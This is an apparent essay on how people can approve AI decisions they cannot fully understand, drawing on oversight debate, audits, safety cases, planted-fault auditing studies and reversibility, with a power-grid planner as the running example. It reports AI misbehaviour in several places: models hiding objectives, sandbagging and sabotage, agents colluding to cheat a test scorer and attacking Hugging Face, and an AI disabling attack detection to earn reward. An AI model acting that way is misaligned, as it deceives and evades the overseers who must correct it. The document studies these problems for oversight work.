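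Debate has also helped with questions on which people already hold strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one, by up to about 10 per cent. Experts had already established whether these claims were true.

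AI judges have a weakness that a skilful debater might exploit. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that language models were more likely to give up an answer when a rebuttal contained more reasoning, even if that reasoning was wrong. They were less likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones. A casual, confident rebuttal persuaded them most often, 84.5 per cent of the time in one test, but was among the least likely to lead them to the right answer.

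Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) asked how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated it as a contest and used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating in a contest is *g* points below its opponent's, its expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(*g*/400))

An overseer 200 points behind would win about 24 per cent of the time, one 400 points behind about 9 per cent, and one 800 points behind about 1 per cent. A gap in general ability does not always produce an equal gap in a particular contest, so Engels and colleagues measured the relationship in four games played by language models. They estimated that an overseer 400 points behind in general ability would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0 per cent in finding planted flaws in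 code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game.

These estimates already allow for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. The success rates fall further as the gap between judge and system grows. The estimates come from simple games and a fitted curve, so they are not forecasts for a power grid. Still, they give reason to doubt that a method that works with today's gap will keep working with a larger one.

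None of these experiments tested judges on matters that no human understands. The judges had not read the story or could not solve the problem, but someone else had read it or could solve it, and the researchers scored the judges against that person's answer. Formal mathematics now offers a way to test judges on questions beyond anyone's understanding. Researchers could take theorems that an AI system has proved in Lean but whose proofs no person has followed, add some false statements that Lean can refute, and have two AI systems debate each one in ordinary language. The judge would decide without access to Lean, and the researchers would use Lean's results to score the decisions.

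## What can audits and safety cases supply?

The grid engineer has no time to investigate the company that built the planning system. An outside party could spend several months examining the system or its developer, and give her an opinion before the system draws up its first plan. Such an examination is called an audit. The developer can also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An auditor may then examine the safety case. Both the audit and the safety case bear on how far she can rely on the system, though neither would explain tonight's plan to her.

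### The steps of an audit

An audit needs a claim specific enough to examine, and "the planner is safe" is too vague. The developer might instead claim that it tested the version now in the control room on 2,000 simulated nights, and that none of the plans overloaded a power line.

The auditor and the developer then agree on what the auditor can access. An auditor who can only run the planner can try it on new nights. With the developer's logs, she can also find out whether the developer ran 2,600 tests and reported only the best 2,000. With the software itself, she can confirm that the control room uses the version the developer tested.

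The auditor might next check the tests by repeating 100 of the 2,000 nights, chosen at random. If the developer had misreported 40 of the 2,000, she would have about an 87 per cent chance of repeating at least one misreported night. If it had misreported only two, her chance would be about 10 per cent.

An auditor's opinion should cover only what she examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a limited opinion, in which auditors who used a system through its programming interface for three weeks found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

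If the grid auditor finds nothing wrong, the engineer can infer that the developer probably reported its tests honestly on the whole. She cannot infer that the planner is safe in untested conditions or that tonight's plan is good. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the auditor was to find a fault if there was one.

### Searching models for planted secrets

Researchers can measure that likelihood by planting a fault and asking auditors to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue high ratings from automatic judges by exploiting the judges' quirks, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then searched for it, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three could examine the model's internal workings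 and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. With so few teams, the experiment cannot separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

AI auditors can repeat such a search from scratch, which people cannot do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single AI auditor found the same objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many auditors raised the rate to 42 per cent. These rates may overstate the auditors' ability, because the researchers had developed them on the same puzzle.

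Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58 per cent with the best tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the audited model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2 per cent.

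Deeper access did not always help. Tools for examining a model's internal activity improved results on some of the easier models but lowered them by three to four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confessing. One tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false confessions.

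At these rates a clean audit, like a weak monitor's failure to find anything, is only mildly reassuring. Say the engineer initially puts the chance of a hidden fault at 5 per cent, and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 2.2 per cent if the audit finds such faults 58 per cent of the time, and to 3.9 per cent if it finds them 22 per cent of the time.

However, auditors do raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise models that perform below their real ability when tested. One team trained five models, two of which did this. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they cleared was hiding its ability. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified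 two correctly, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5.

The experiment was small, and the first team was trying to fool the auditors. A more useful result was that training on a single correct answer to a test question made both of the underperforming models show their full ability on that test. A developer could take this precaution with every model without knowing which ones need it. The harmless models sometimes improved too, so the method does not reliably identify the underperforming ones.

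Anthropic has tested the audit it runs on its models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each model, and Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, read the results. He identified all five models within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid clear evidence in individual ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they did, so the test supports only the claim that the audit would catch a careless saboteur.

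*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes clinical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. An auditor who could only question a model found its bias more often when the model expressed it more readily (a correlation of 0.79). Audits that rely only on questioning are therefore least informative about systems that rarely reveal their biases.

### Four levels of assurance

An engineer who receives a clean audit opinion needs to know whether the audit took three weeks or three years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

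| Level | Time and access | What auditors might conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one system and some internal documents | Standard tests revealed no dangerous ability | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to bring out |
| 2. Moderate | Months; deeper access, logs, decision records and interviews | The company's tests are repeatable, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside their samples; secret training of models; sophisticated fraud |
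| 3. High | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks, several audit teams and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to an agreed restriction, even if it has tried to evade it | Wholly new methods of evasion |

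Auditors at the first two levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of frontier systems and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered the first level achievable immediately, the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. Their rough cost estimates run from $300,000 for a first-level audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but they are frank about what each level would miss.

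They also warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from an audit of one system. A developer may have many versions of a model, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. A change to a filter or tool can also make an accurate opinion out of date within days. They therefore want each opinion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

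### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work in isolation, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They traced a random sample of messages back to these records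 and concluded that the agents in them had sent well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

The records from the first two visits alone would have given the investigators a weaker basis for their report. OpenAI had supplied about 285 records for those visits, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out what was missing, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 records for the third visit, including some it had already supplied. As a result, the investigators substantially revised and expanded their report.

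The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies would succeed. The agreed scope excluded these questions. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

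The records were also too long to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. These AI agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and METR expects that others remain. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no specific instance of it lying to them, but could not rule this out.

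OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

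A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that American aircraft accident investigators have, required by law if necessary. METR's report is good evidence about what the agents did in July, but an approver deciding whether to use OpenAI's next system would learn little from it about whether the company had fixed the problem.

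Companies have since promised outsiders more access. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord that provides for external auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so its value to an approver will depend on which auditors the companies appoint and what they let the auditors see.

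### The parts of a safety case

An audit opinion may tell the engineer little about how the evidence fits together. A safety case should set this out. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describe its main parts as claims, argument and evidence. The top claim for the grid might be that the planner is safe enough to write the daily plan until next March, on the present network, as long as the automatic switches remain in service. The argument could divide this into four smaller claims:

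- the planner produces a catastrophic plan on at most 0.3 per cent of nights;
- the switches fail to stop such a plan at most once in 10,000 times;
- the switches share no data or software with the planner;
- the developer has not changed the planner since the tests.

The evidence for these claims would be the record of 1,000 nights, workbench tests of the switches, the wiring plans and a digital fingerprint of the software. The developer should then list whatever might defeat the argument. For example, the 0.3 per cent figure depends on the assumptions that the nights are independent and that people noticed every failure. Barrett and colleagues accept such simplifications if they are true enough for the decision, and the developer has to show that they are.

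The approver can test each part separately. If she is 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20 per cent, so she can be at least 80 per cent sure that all four are true. More claims would lower this figure, because the argument fails if any of them is false.

She can also use a safety case to work out which news matters. If the developer updates the planner tonight, the fourth claim is false and she should not rely on the case until somebody repeats the tests. She can recognise this without understanding any of the plans.

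Barrett and colleagues warn that a good safety case may no longer be evidence that the people who wrote it understand the system, as it was in the past. Companies now work under greater time pressure, and an AI can write a coherent case that no person has thought through. Barrett and colleagues would therefore also assess what the decision-maker understands. They found another practical difficulty when they tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Such a customer needs the AI developer's safety case as part of its own, but developers of frontier systems do not currently provide one.

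### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied for decades on this kind of evidence, which sometimes comes from the companies they regulate. The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of checking that a design meets its rules, because it lacks the staff to do it all. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017.

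The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing told the FAA in its safety assessment that the software could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during flight testing, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software also relied on a single sensor. After false readings, it repeatedly pushed down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 and killed 346 people.

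An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Department of Justice that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

The FAA's engineers could have understood MCAS, which was far simpler than a neural network. They approved it without understanding it because the manufacturer's assurances, which described an earlier version of the software, seemed to make that unnecessary. The FAA had long certified safe aircraft in this way, and one disaster does not show that delegation usually fails. But the grid engineer has less chance of noticing an outdated assurance, because she could not check the planner's reasoning even if she became suspicious.

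### Comfort and independence

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that audits often produce comfort instead of knowledge. Auditors cannot examine all of an organisation's work, so they examine its internal controls. The organisation then learns to produce the records that auditors want. A grid auditor might confirm that a committee had signed every update to the planner, even though the updates made the planner more dangerous. If the engineer became less careful because of the audit, she would be worse off than without it.

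An operator can test Power's charge for a particular audit by planting faults and counting how many of the faulty systems receive a clean opinion. If auditors pass sound and faulty systems equally often, their opinion provides only comfort. Bowman's success with the five models is evidence of some knowledge, though his own company designed the test. Brundage and colleagues want an independent body to check auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

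Auditors can establish which version of the planner is running, whether the developer concealed failures and whether the backup switches work, even if they understand the planner no better than the engineer does. She can use these facts. But auditors can't supply the reasons for tonight's plan, and an audit opinion that implied that they could would mislead her. METR's investigation also suggests that auditors will themselves have to defer to AI systems as the amount of evidence grows.

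An auditor's dependence on the developer is harder to remove. One who needs the developer's money or permission has a reason to keep it happy. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties and imposing waiting periods on people who move between developers and auditors. At their third level, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. But METR took no payment and still worried about goodwill, because OpenAI could have refused it access. A legal right of access would help. Without one, auditors can treat an unjustified refusal of information as a reason for a worse opinion, as financial auditors do.

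### Combining assurances

Even if each of these assurances is weak, several together may be strong, depending on how much the faults they miss overlap. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of faults, and do so independently, 1 per cent of faults will get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second check adds nothing, and 10 per cent will still get past both.

Suppose two checks review one grid plan a day, 1 plan in 100 is bad, and each check misses 1 bad plan in 10. A bad plan gets past both checks about once in 27 years if their misses are independent, but about once in three years if they always miss the same plans.

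Partial overlap also limits how much extra checks can help. Suppose two checks are both unable to detect the same 5 per cent of faults, and each independently misses about 5.3 per cent of the rest. Each check still misses 10 per cent overall, but together they miss about 5.3 per cent of all faults. Adding more checks with the same blind spot could never bring this below 5 per cent.

Checks by different AI systems may overlap in this way. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how similar language models are by how much their mistakes coincide, after adjusting for chance agreement. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. An operator that used one language model to monitor the planner, another to debate its plans and a third to audit its developer might therefore have far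 less protection than three independent checks would provide.

A second check can also do more harm than good. Suppose each check catches 90 per cent of bad plans and independently rejects 5 per cent of good ones. Under the stakes assumed earlier, in which a good plan gains one unit and a bad one loses 50, the second check would save about 0.045 units a night by catching more bad plans but lose about 0.047 by rejecting more good ones.

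Checks are more likely to be independent when they work in different ways. A faulty weather forecast could mislead both the planner and an AI reviewer that uses the same forecast, but it would not affect a switch that responds to the current in a power line. The operator can also plant faults to measure how often two checks miss the same ones. If it plants 200 faults and each check misses 20, independent checks would be expected to miss about two of the same faults. If both miss the same 12, their joint miss rate is 6 per cent, six times the 1 per cent the operator would get by multiplying their individual rates.

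## Should approval be refused wherever understanding fails?

Even if several independent checks find nothing wrong, the grid engineer will be approving a plan whose reasons nobody knows. She could instead follow a strict rule and reject every proposal she does not understand, however good the system's record.

How much the company loses by following the rule depends on how much she understands. If she understands none of the planner's proposals, she will reject them all and the company will gain nothing. Under the stakes assumed earlier, approving everything earns 0.49 units a night. Even if the rule stopped every bad plan, she would have to understand at least half of the good ones for it to earn more than that. The rule looks better when the planner is bad enough that approving everything would lose money.

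### Making the AI teach its approver

The best versions of the rule try to increase what the approver understands. One version applies during training. Christiano uses the term *informed oversight* for an overseer's ability to work out everything an AI knows about how good its proposed action is. In an online discussion, another participant asked why the overseer could not give a low rating to any action whose rationale she did not understand, so that the system would learn to propose actions she could follow. Her understanding would limit the system at first, but other AI systems could help her with harder questions, and the limit would rise. The AI could also supply its rationale with each action, as a hint.

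In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests that AI systems in use should ask for human approval before they take any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the rationale, benefits and drawbacks rather than just press "Okay", so the AI might have to teach them the background and perhaps quiz them. Schulman calls this a leash, though the AI would enforce the limit on itself. He thinks developers could start with simple cases, such as an assistant that asks before it spends its user's money or gives a password to another site.

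The value of the quiz depends on who writes it. If the planner both teaches the engineer and tests her, she may pass by repeating what it told her. It could teach her why grids need spare capacity and ask about tonight's total, without mentioning that most of the reserve cannot reach the south. In a worse case from the discussion of informed oversight, a system searches for a plan that serves a harmful aim, looks good to the overseer and comes with a normal explanation. An approver following the strict rule would accept that plan and reject a good one that nobody could explain.

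### Lessons from AlphaZero

Some evidence suggests that people can learn ideas a machine discovered on its own. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used mathematical optimisation to find patterns in the program's internal activity that represent concepts. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions that illustrated them. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search for new concepts inside such a program to looking for a needle in a haystack.

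Approvers can therefore sometimes be taught what they don't understand, even when no human had the idea before. But the study does not establish how often. *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025) reprints the journal's summary, according to which the researchers looked for concepts that were "novel yet teachable", so we can infer little from their success about concepts that people could not learn. The pupils were also four of the best players in the world. And a player who finds the right move more often may still be unable to explain why it is right.

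Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a reason to expect limits. They studied a different chess program, which plays at grandmaster level and calculates its moves in a series of layers. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre of the board, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which drive the program's superior play. People may still be able to learn what the deeper layers represent, but familiar ideas describe those layers less well.

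The grid operator could not run such a course between receiving tonight's plan and six o'clock. Over several months, though, its researchers might find that the planner often keeps reserves near wind farms with uncertain output, and teach the engineers to recognise the pattern. The engineers would then understand more of the ordinary plans, but they would probably learn to follow the unusual ones, which worry them most, last.

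### What the strict rule gives up

Christiano objects that the strict rule draws no clear line, because any real action has many consequences that people understand and many that they do not. For example, the engineer understands the older planning method. She knows that starting a southern power station will raise the voltage nearby, but she does not know what the start will do to a worn bearing in the turbine. If she took the rule literally, she would have to reject the older method's plans as well.

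He also argues that people who follow the rule can't benefit from knowledge that only the AI has. The strict rule forbids an action that reliably turns out well if the reason is very hard to discover. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and patients would have lost a great deal if doctors had waited for that explanation. Other AI systems might eventually help people understand such an action, but Christiano expects that by then the main system would be proposing more sophisticated actions that were even harder to understand. A company that refused them all would fall behind competitors that approved some.

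Judging actions only by whether they seem to have worked is no solution either. Christiano gives the example of an AI that protects its owner from attack and earns a reward whenever the owner sees no sign of an attack. The AI can earn the reward by disabling whatever would have revealed the attack. He therefore wants the overseer to have the information the AI has about the merits of its action, which requires less than understanding everything it does. The engineer would not have to follow the planner's whole search, but if the planner internally represented the fact that the reserve could not reach the south, she would need to know that fact. Christiano thinks it is far from obvious how to guarantee that the overseer gets such information.

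Schulman calls his proposal deeply flawed. Companies would press to remove the leash because it would slow them down. If each lesson took half an hour, an approver could handle only 16 decisions in an eight-hour day. He worries more that regulators would be pressured to stop AI systems from doing work they ought to be able to do. He compares this to the New York subway, whose trains still have conductors because, he says, their union lobbied for them. A rule meant to make people understand decisions could end up protecting jobs in which people approve decisions without understanding them.

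### Deciding which gaps matter

If every approver is ignorant of something, a workable rule has to separate the gaps that matter from those that do not. To do this, Barrett and colleagues propose that the person responsible for a decision write a statement claiming that she understands enough to make it, and mark each part of the claim as *direct grasp* or *warranted deference*. Direct grasp means that she can reconstruct, explain and defend that part herself. Warranted deference means that she cannot reconstruct it, but knows what role it plays and has good grounds, which she must state, to trust the understanding of those who produced it.

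To show that she grasps something, she demonstrates five capabilities:

- *reason*: trace how the main claims follow from the evidence;
- *explain*: give an account of the matter in her own words;
- *predict*: say what would happen if something changed;
- *challenge*: come up with plausible objections and spot weak assumptions;
- *revise*: say how the case would have to change to support the decision.

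She applies these to the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and the choice of that decision over another. An approver might understand everything about tonight's plan and the older method but never ask whether she could approve a version of the plan that keeps more of the reserve in the south.

Barrett and colleagues also devised tests of these capabilities. The tests are better than a quiz written by the AI because other people set them. In one, an expert prepares several changes to the system and keeps them secret until the test, when the approver writes down her prediction for each before learning the answer. In another, she looks for errors that the expert has planted in an analysis of the system, without knowing how many there are. She might also explain the case to a colleague, who must then restate it correctly.

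The approver lists what she does not grasp in a register. For each gap she records how much she grasps (nothing, only its role, part of it or all of it) and whether her decision depends on grasping it. If the decision does not depend on it, she notes the gap and moves on. If it does, she must fill the gap, defer with stated grounds or decline to decide. The grid engineer's register might include these entries:

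| Gap | How much she grasps | Does her decision depend on grasping it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculations that led the planner to this plan | Nothing | No, if her checks cover every serious way the plan could fail | Notes the gap and takes no further action |
| How colleagues tested the automatic switches | Only its role | Yes | Defers to the test engineers, and records what they tested and why she trusts them |
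| Whether the north-western reserve could reach the south | Part of it | Yes | Simulates the loss of the largest southern station before six o'clock, or rejects the plan |

She can defer to the test engineers on the switches because they understand them. Nobody understands how the planner's calculations led to this plan, so she cannot defer to anyone in this way on the calculations. She can approve the plan only if her decision does not depend on understanding them, so her approval depends mostly on the condition in that entry. If she had never thought of the stranded reserve, the third entry would be missing and she would wrongly believe her checks were complete.

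Barrett and colleagues know that a register can omit gaps nobody has noticed, so they ask the approver to record any unease and treat it as a reason to search harder. In their trial, one participant was wary because the safety argument seemed so complete, and warned that a good argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

The trial was a role-play about the fictional robotics company and its coding agent. A team of four worked on it for 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. The team began by asking whether to deploy an AI model across the company, but found objections to the safety argument that it could not answer. It ended by asking instead whether to pay for more safety controls and evidence, so that someone could decide on deployment later. Writing the statements also made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a case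 they had helped to build. One wrote that they did not understand at all how the case had arrived at its target probability of 1 in 10,000, although the decision depended on it.

However, nobody took the tests of understanding, so the trial provides no evidence that they can distinguish real understanding from fluency, or that people who pass them approve fewer bad proposals. The company was fictional, so the team also had no real evidence about the new controls. Barrett and colleagues leave open how to justify a long chain of deference, for example when a chief executive relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

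### Stating what would have changed the answer

The register records what the approver doesn't understand, but a careless approver could fill it in and still approve everything. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given whatever the content. His remedy is to require, for every consequential choice, a statement of what would have changed it. This applies to people's choices as well as to those of AI systems. The engineer could write that she would have rejected the plan if the simulated loss of the largest southern station had left homes without power. Her colleagues could then give her a plan that fails this simulation and see whether she rejects it. She can state and apply this condition without knowing why the planner chose the plan.

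Lumbroso uses criminal sentencing in Virginia to show what happens without such records. Judges there received recommendations, based on a risk score, to give some offenders alternative punishment. The state counted how often judges complied with its sentencing guidelines, but judges could follow or ignore a recommendation without giving a reason if the sentence stayed within the guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. Lumbroso does not claim that written reasons would have reduced the disparity, because people can also invent reasons for what they have already decided.

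People also tend to describe the consequences of a mistake in these conditions, rather than what would change the decision. Lumbroso audited ten conditions from his own projects and found this error in all of them. An engineer who wrote "if this is wrong, we lose 50 units" would have made the same error, because nobody could use that sentence to predict when she would say no, even if it were true.

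He proposes a two-part test for an AI system's records. In the grid case, a colleague who took no part in the planning would read only the planner's record of its choice. She would then predict the effect of one change that should matter according to the record, such as a firmer wind forecast, and one that should not, such as new names for the power stations. Her team would run the same version of the planner again, with and without each change, and without showing it the record. If the plan stayed the same under the firmer forecast, the stated condition might not have affected the choice. If the plan changed with the names, the record might have left out a real influence, or the planner might be unstable. Either result would be a reason to investigate.

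A system could not easily pass this test with vague reasons, but Lumbroso has not yet run it on any case. He also has not compared approvers who had such records with approvers who had only the proposal and its evidence.

### When small steps can replace understanding

An approver who cannot tell whether a change is good may still be able to try it and undo it. Suppose the planner recommends keeping the reserve in the north-west for a year, and the engineer considers it equally likely that this would gain one unit a night or lose ten. If she had to commit for the whole year, the average result would be a loss of about 1,640 units, so she should refuse. If her staff would notice a bad change and reverse it within a week, she would be equally likely to lose 70 units or gain 365, for an average gain of about 150. She would break even on average if a bad change lasted a little over 36 nights.

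She knows no more about the planner's reasons in the second case than in the first, but she now knows how soon her staff would detect a loss and how quickly they could restore the old arrangement. Small steps therefore let an overseer rely on knowing how a loss would be detected and reversed instead of on understanding the proposal, and that knowledge is often much easier to get.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, applies the same idea to computer security. An AI system that defends a network might isolate a suspicious computer at once, because staff can reconnect it later, but need a person's confirmation before it permanently changes access rights. Dykstra argues that accountable people must decide in advance which actions count as reversible, rather than leave the AI system to judge while it is acting. He also suggests that permission to proceed despite an unknown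 can expire. A security team might tolerate an hour of not knowing why the system isolated a computer during an attack, but not a month.

Barrett and colleagues reach a similar position on very uncertain decisions. When people can foresee only the next step, they need to be able to recover if it is a mistake, and they need the resources to find out what could follow it. The need to be able to recover also explains why the same gap in understanding can be acceptable for one decision and not for another. In the robotics trial, one participant did not know whether the company could find and recall faulty code in robots it had already sold. Not knowing this did not matter to a decision about further investment, but it would matter to a decision to deploy the agent, because switching the agent off would not remove its code from customers' factories.

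Stopping an action does not always undo its effects. The grid operator can return to the older planning method tomorrow, but it cannot reverse the deaths of patients whose medical equipment stops in a blackout tonight. Each night's plan is a small step only if the automatic switches, or something like them, keep the damage small. Similarly, a company that publishes a secret by mistake can delete the page but cannot make its competitors forget it.

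Small steps also fail when harm appears late, as with slowly overheating transformers, or when a system with the wrong aim behaves well only while people can easily reverse what it does.

A series of approvals that are each reversible can also add up to an irreversible change. The operator can switch back to the older method on any given night. But if it relies on the planner for ten years, the engineers who know the older method will retire, and the operator may stop maintaining the software for it. To keep the older method available, the operator would have to use it regularly, perhaps one night a month, and accept the extra cost.

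The strict rule makes most sense when checks cannot cover the serious harms, nobody could undo those harms in time, and the existing arrangement is tolerable. A plan to rebuild the national grid in a single step would meet all three conditions, and the company should refuse it until people understand it much better. If the old grid were already failing, refusal would also be seriously risky, and the engineer would have to compare the two dangers.

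## What if people cannot judge whether the outcome is good?

The grid engineer can compare the dangers of a new grid with those of a failing one because almost everyone agrees that blackouts are bad. She would hesitate only because she does not know what will happen. But a person can also know what will happen and still be unable to judge whether it would be good.

Suppose an AI system working for a health ministry designs a treatment that would let people feel each other's emotions directly. The ministry has tested it on volunteers and has excellent forecasts of its effects on health, crime and divorce, and of what treated people would say about their lives. The minister who must decide whether to approve it knows its consequences about as well as she would know those of a new vaccine. But she has never felt another person's grief from the inside, and she could not learn from any further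 forecast whether a country would be better off if its people could.

### Outcomes that people cannot value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her best-known example, a person can become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires say they love it, but that the person cannot understand what it is like while still human.

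Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. Tasting a durian for the first time is a small example. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what she cares about most. Becoming a vampire would be transformative in both ways, and Paul argues that having a first child may be too.

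On the standard account of rational choice, a person estimates how likely each outcome is and how good it would be for her, then picks the option that is best on average. Paul argues that this fails for transformative experiences, because a person cannot estimate how good an outcome would be if that depends on what it is like to live it. Even if she could, her preferences afterwards might conflict with those she has now, and the standard account has no rule for which to use. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like. Wanting to discover this may be a good reason to have a child, but the minister could hardly give it as her reason for treating a whole country.

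Richard Pettigrew replies in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that a person can treat the value of an outcome as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that shared feeling would improve the average life by 10 units and a 30 per cent chance that it would worsen it by 20. The expected result is a gain of one unit. If she put the chance of improvement at 65 per cent instead, the expected result would be a loss of half a unit, so she needs good grounds for her probabilities.

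She could base them on the volunteers' reports. If 95 in 100 say they would never go back, that seems strong evidence for the treatment, but a treatment that made people content with whatever had happened to them would produce the same reports. The minister needs some reason to think the treatment left the volunteers' judgement intact, and she cannot get it just by asking them.

Paul's argument does not apply to every feature of an outcome. Nobody has to live in constant pain to know it would be bad, so the minister could reject a treatment that caused it. People may be able to recognise many terrible outcomes even when they cannot tell a good one from a mediocre one.

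### Deferring to a superintelligence

If the minister cannot judge the outcome, she might defer to a better judge. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers an AI that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. Its beliefs would probably be more accurate than theirs on most topics, so he proposes that people defer to its opinion whenever feasible. He calls this the principle of epistemic deference. He makes an exception for topics on which people have good reason to think they know better, such as what they are currently thinking if the AI cannot scan their brains.

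Bostrom applies the principle to values as well as facts. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. People once kept slaves and burned cats for entertainment, and people today are probably making serious moral mistakes too. If they gave a superintelligence fixed values, they might make those mistakes permanent. He suggests giving it an abstract standard, such as what people would want if they had thought for longer, and letting it work out what meets that standard.

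The principle of deference applies to a superintelligence's beliefs, not its goals. Bostrom points out that an AI could know exactly what people meant and be indifferent to it, so a minister who followed its advice would also be relying on its honesty. The case for deference is also weaker for values than for facts. If there are moral facts, a better thinker may be better at finding them. But if what is good for people depends on what they care about, the AI has to know what they care about, and its skill at physics is little evidence that it does.

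### Reviewing the future before it happens

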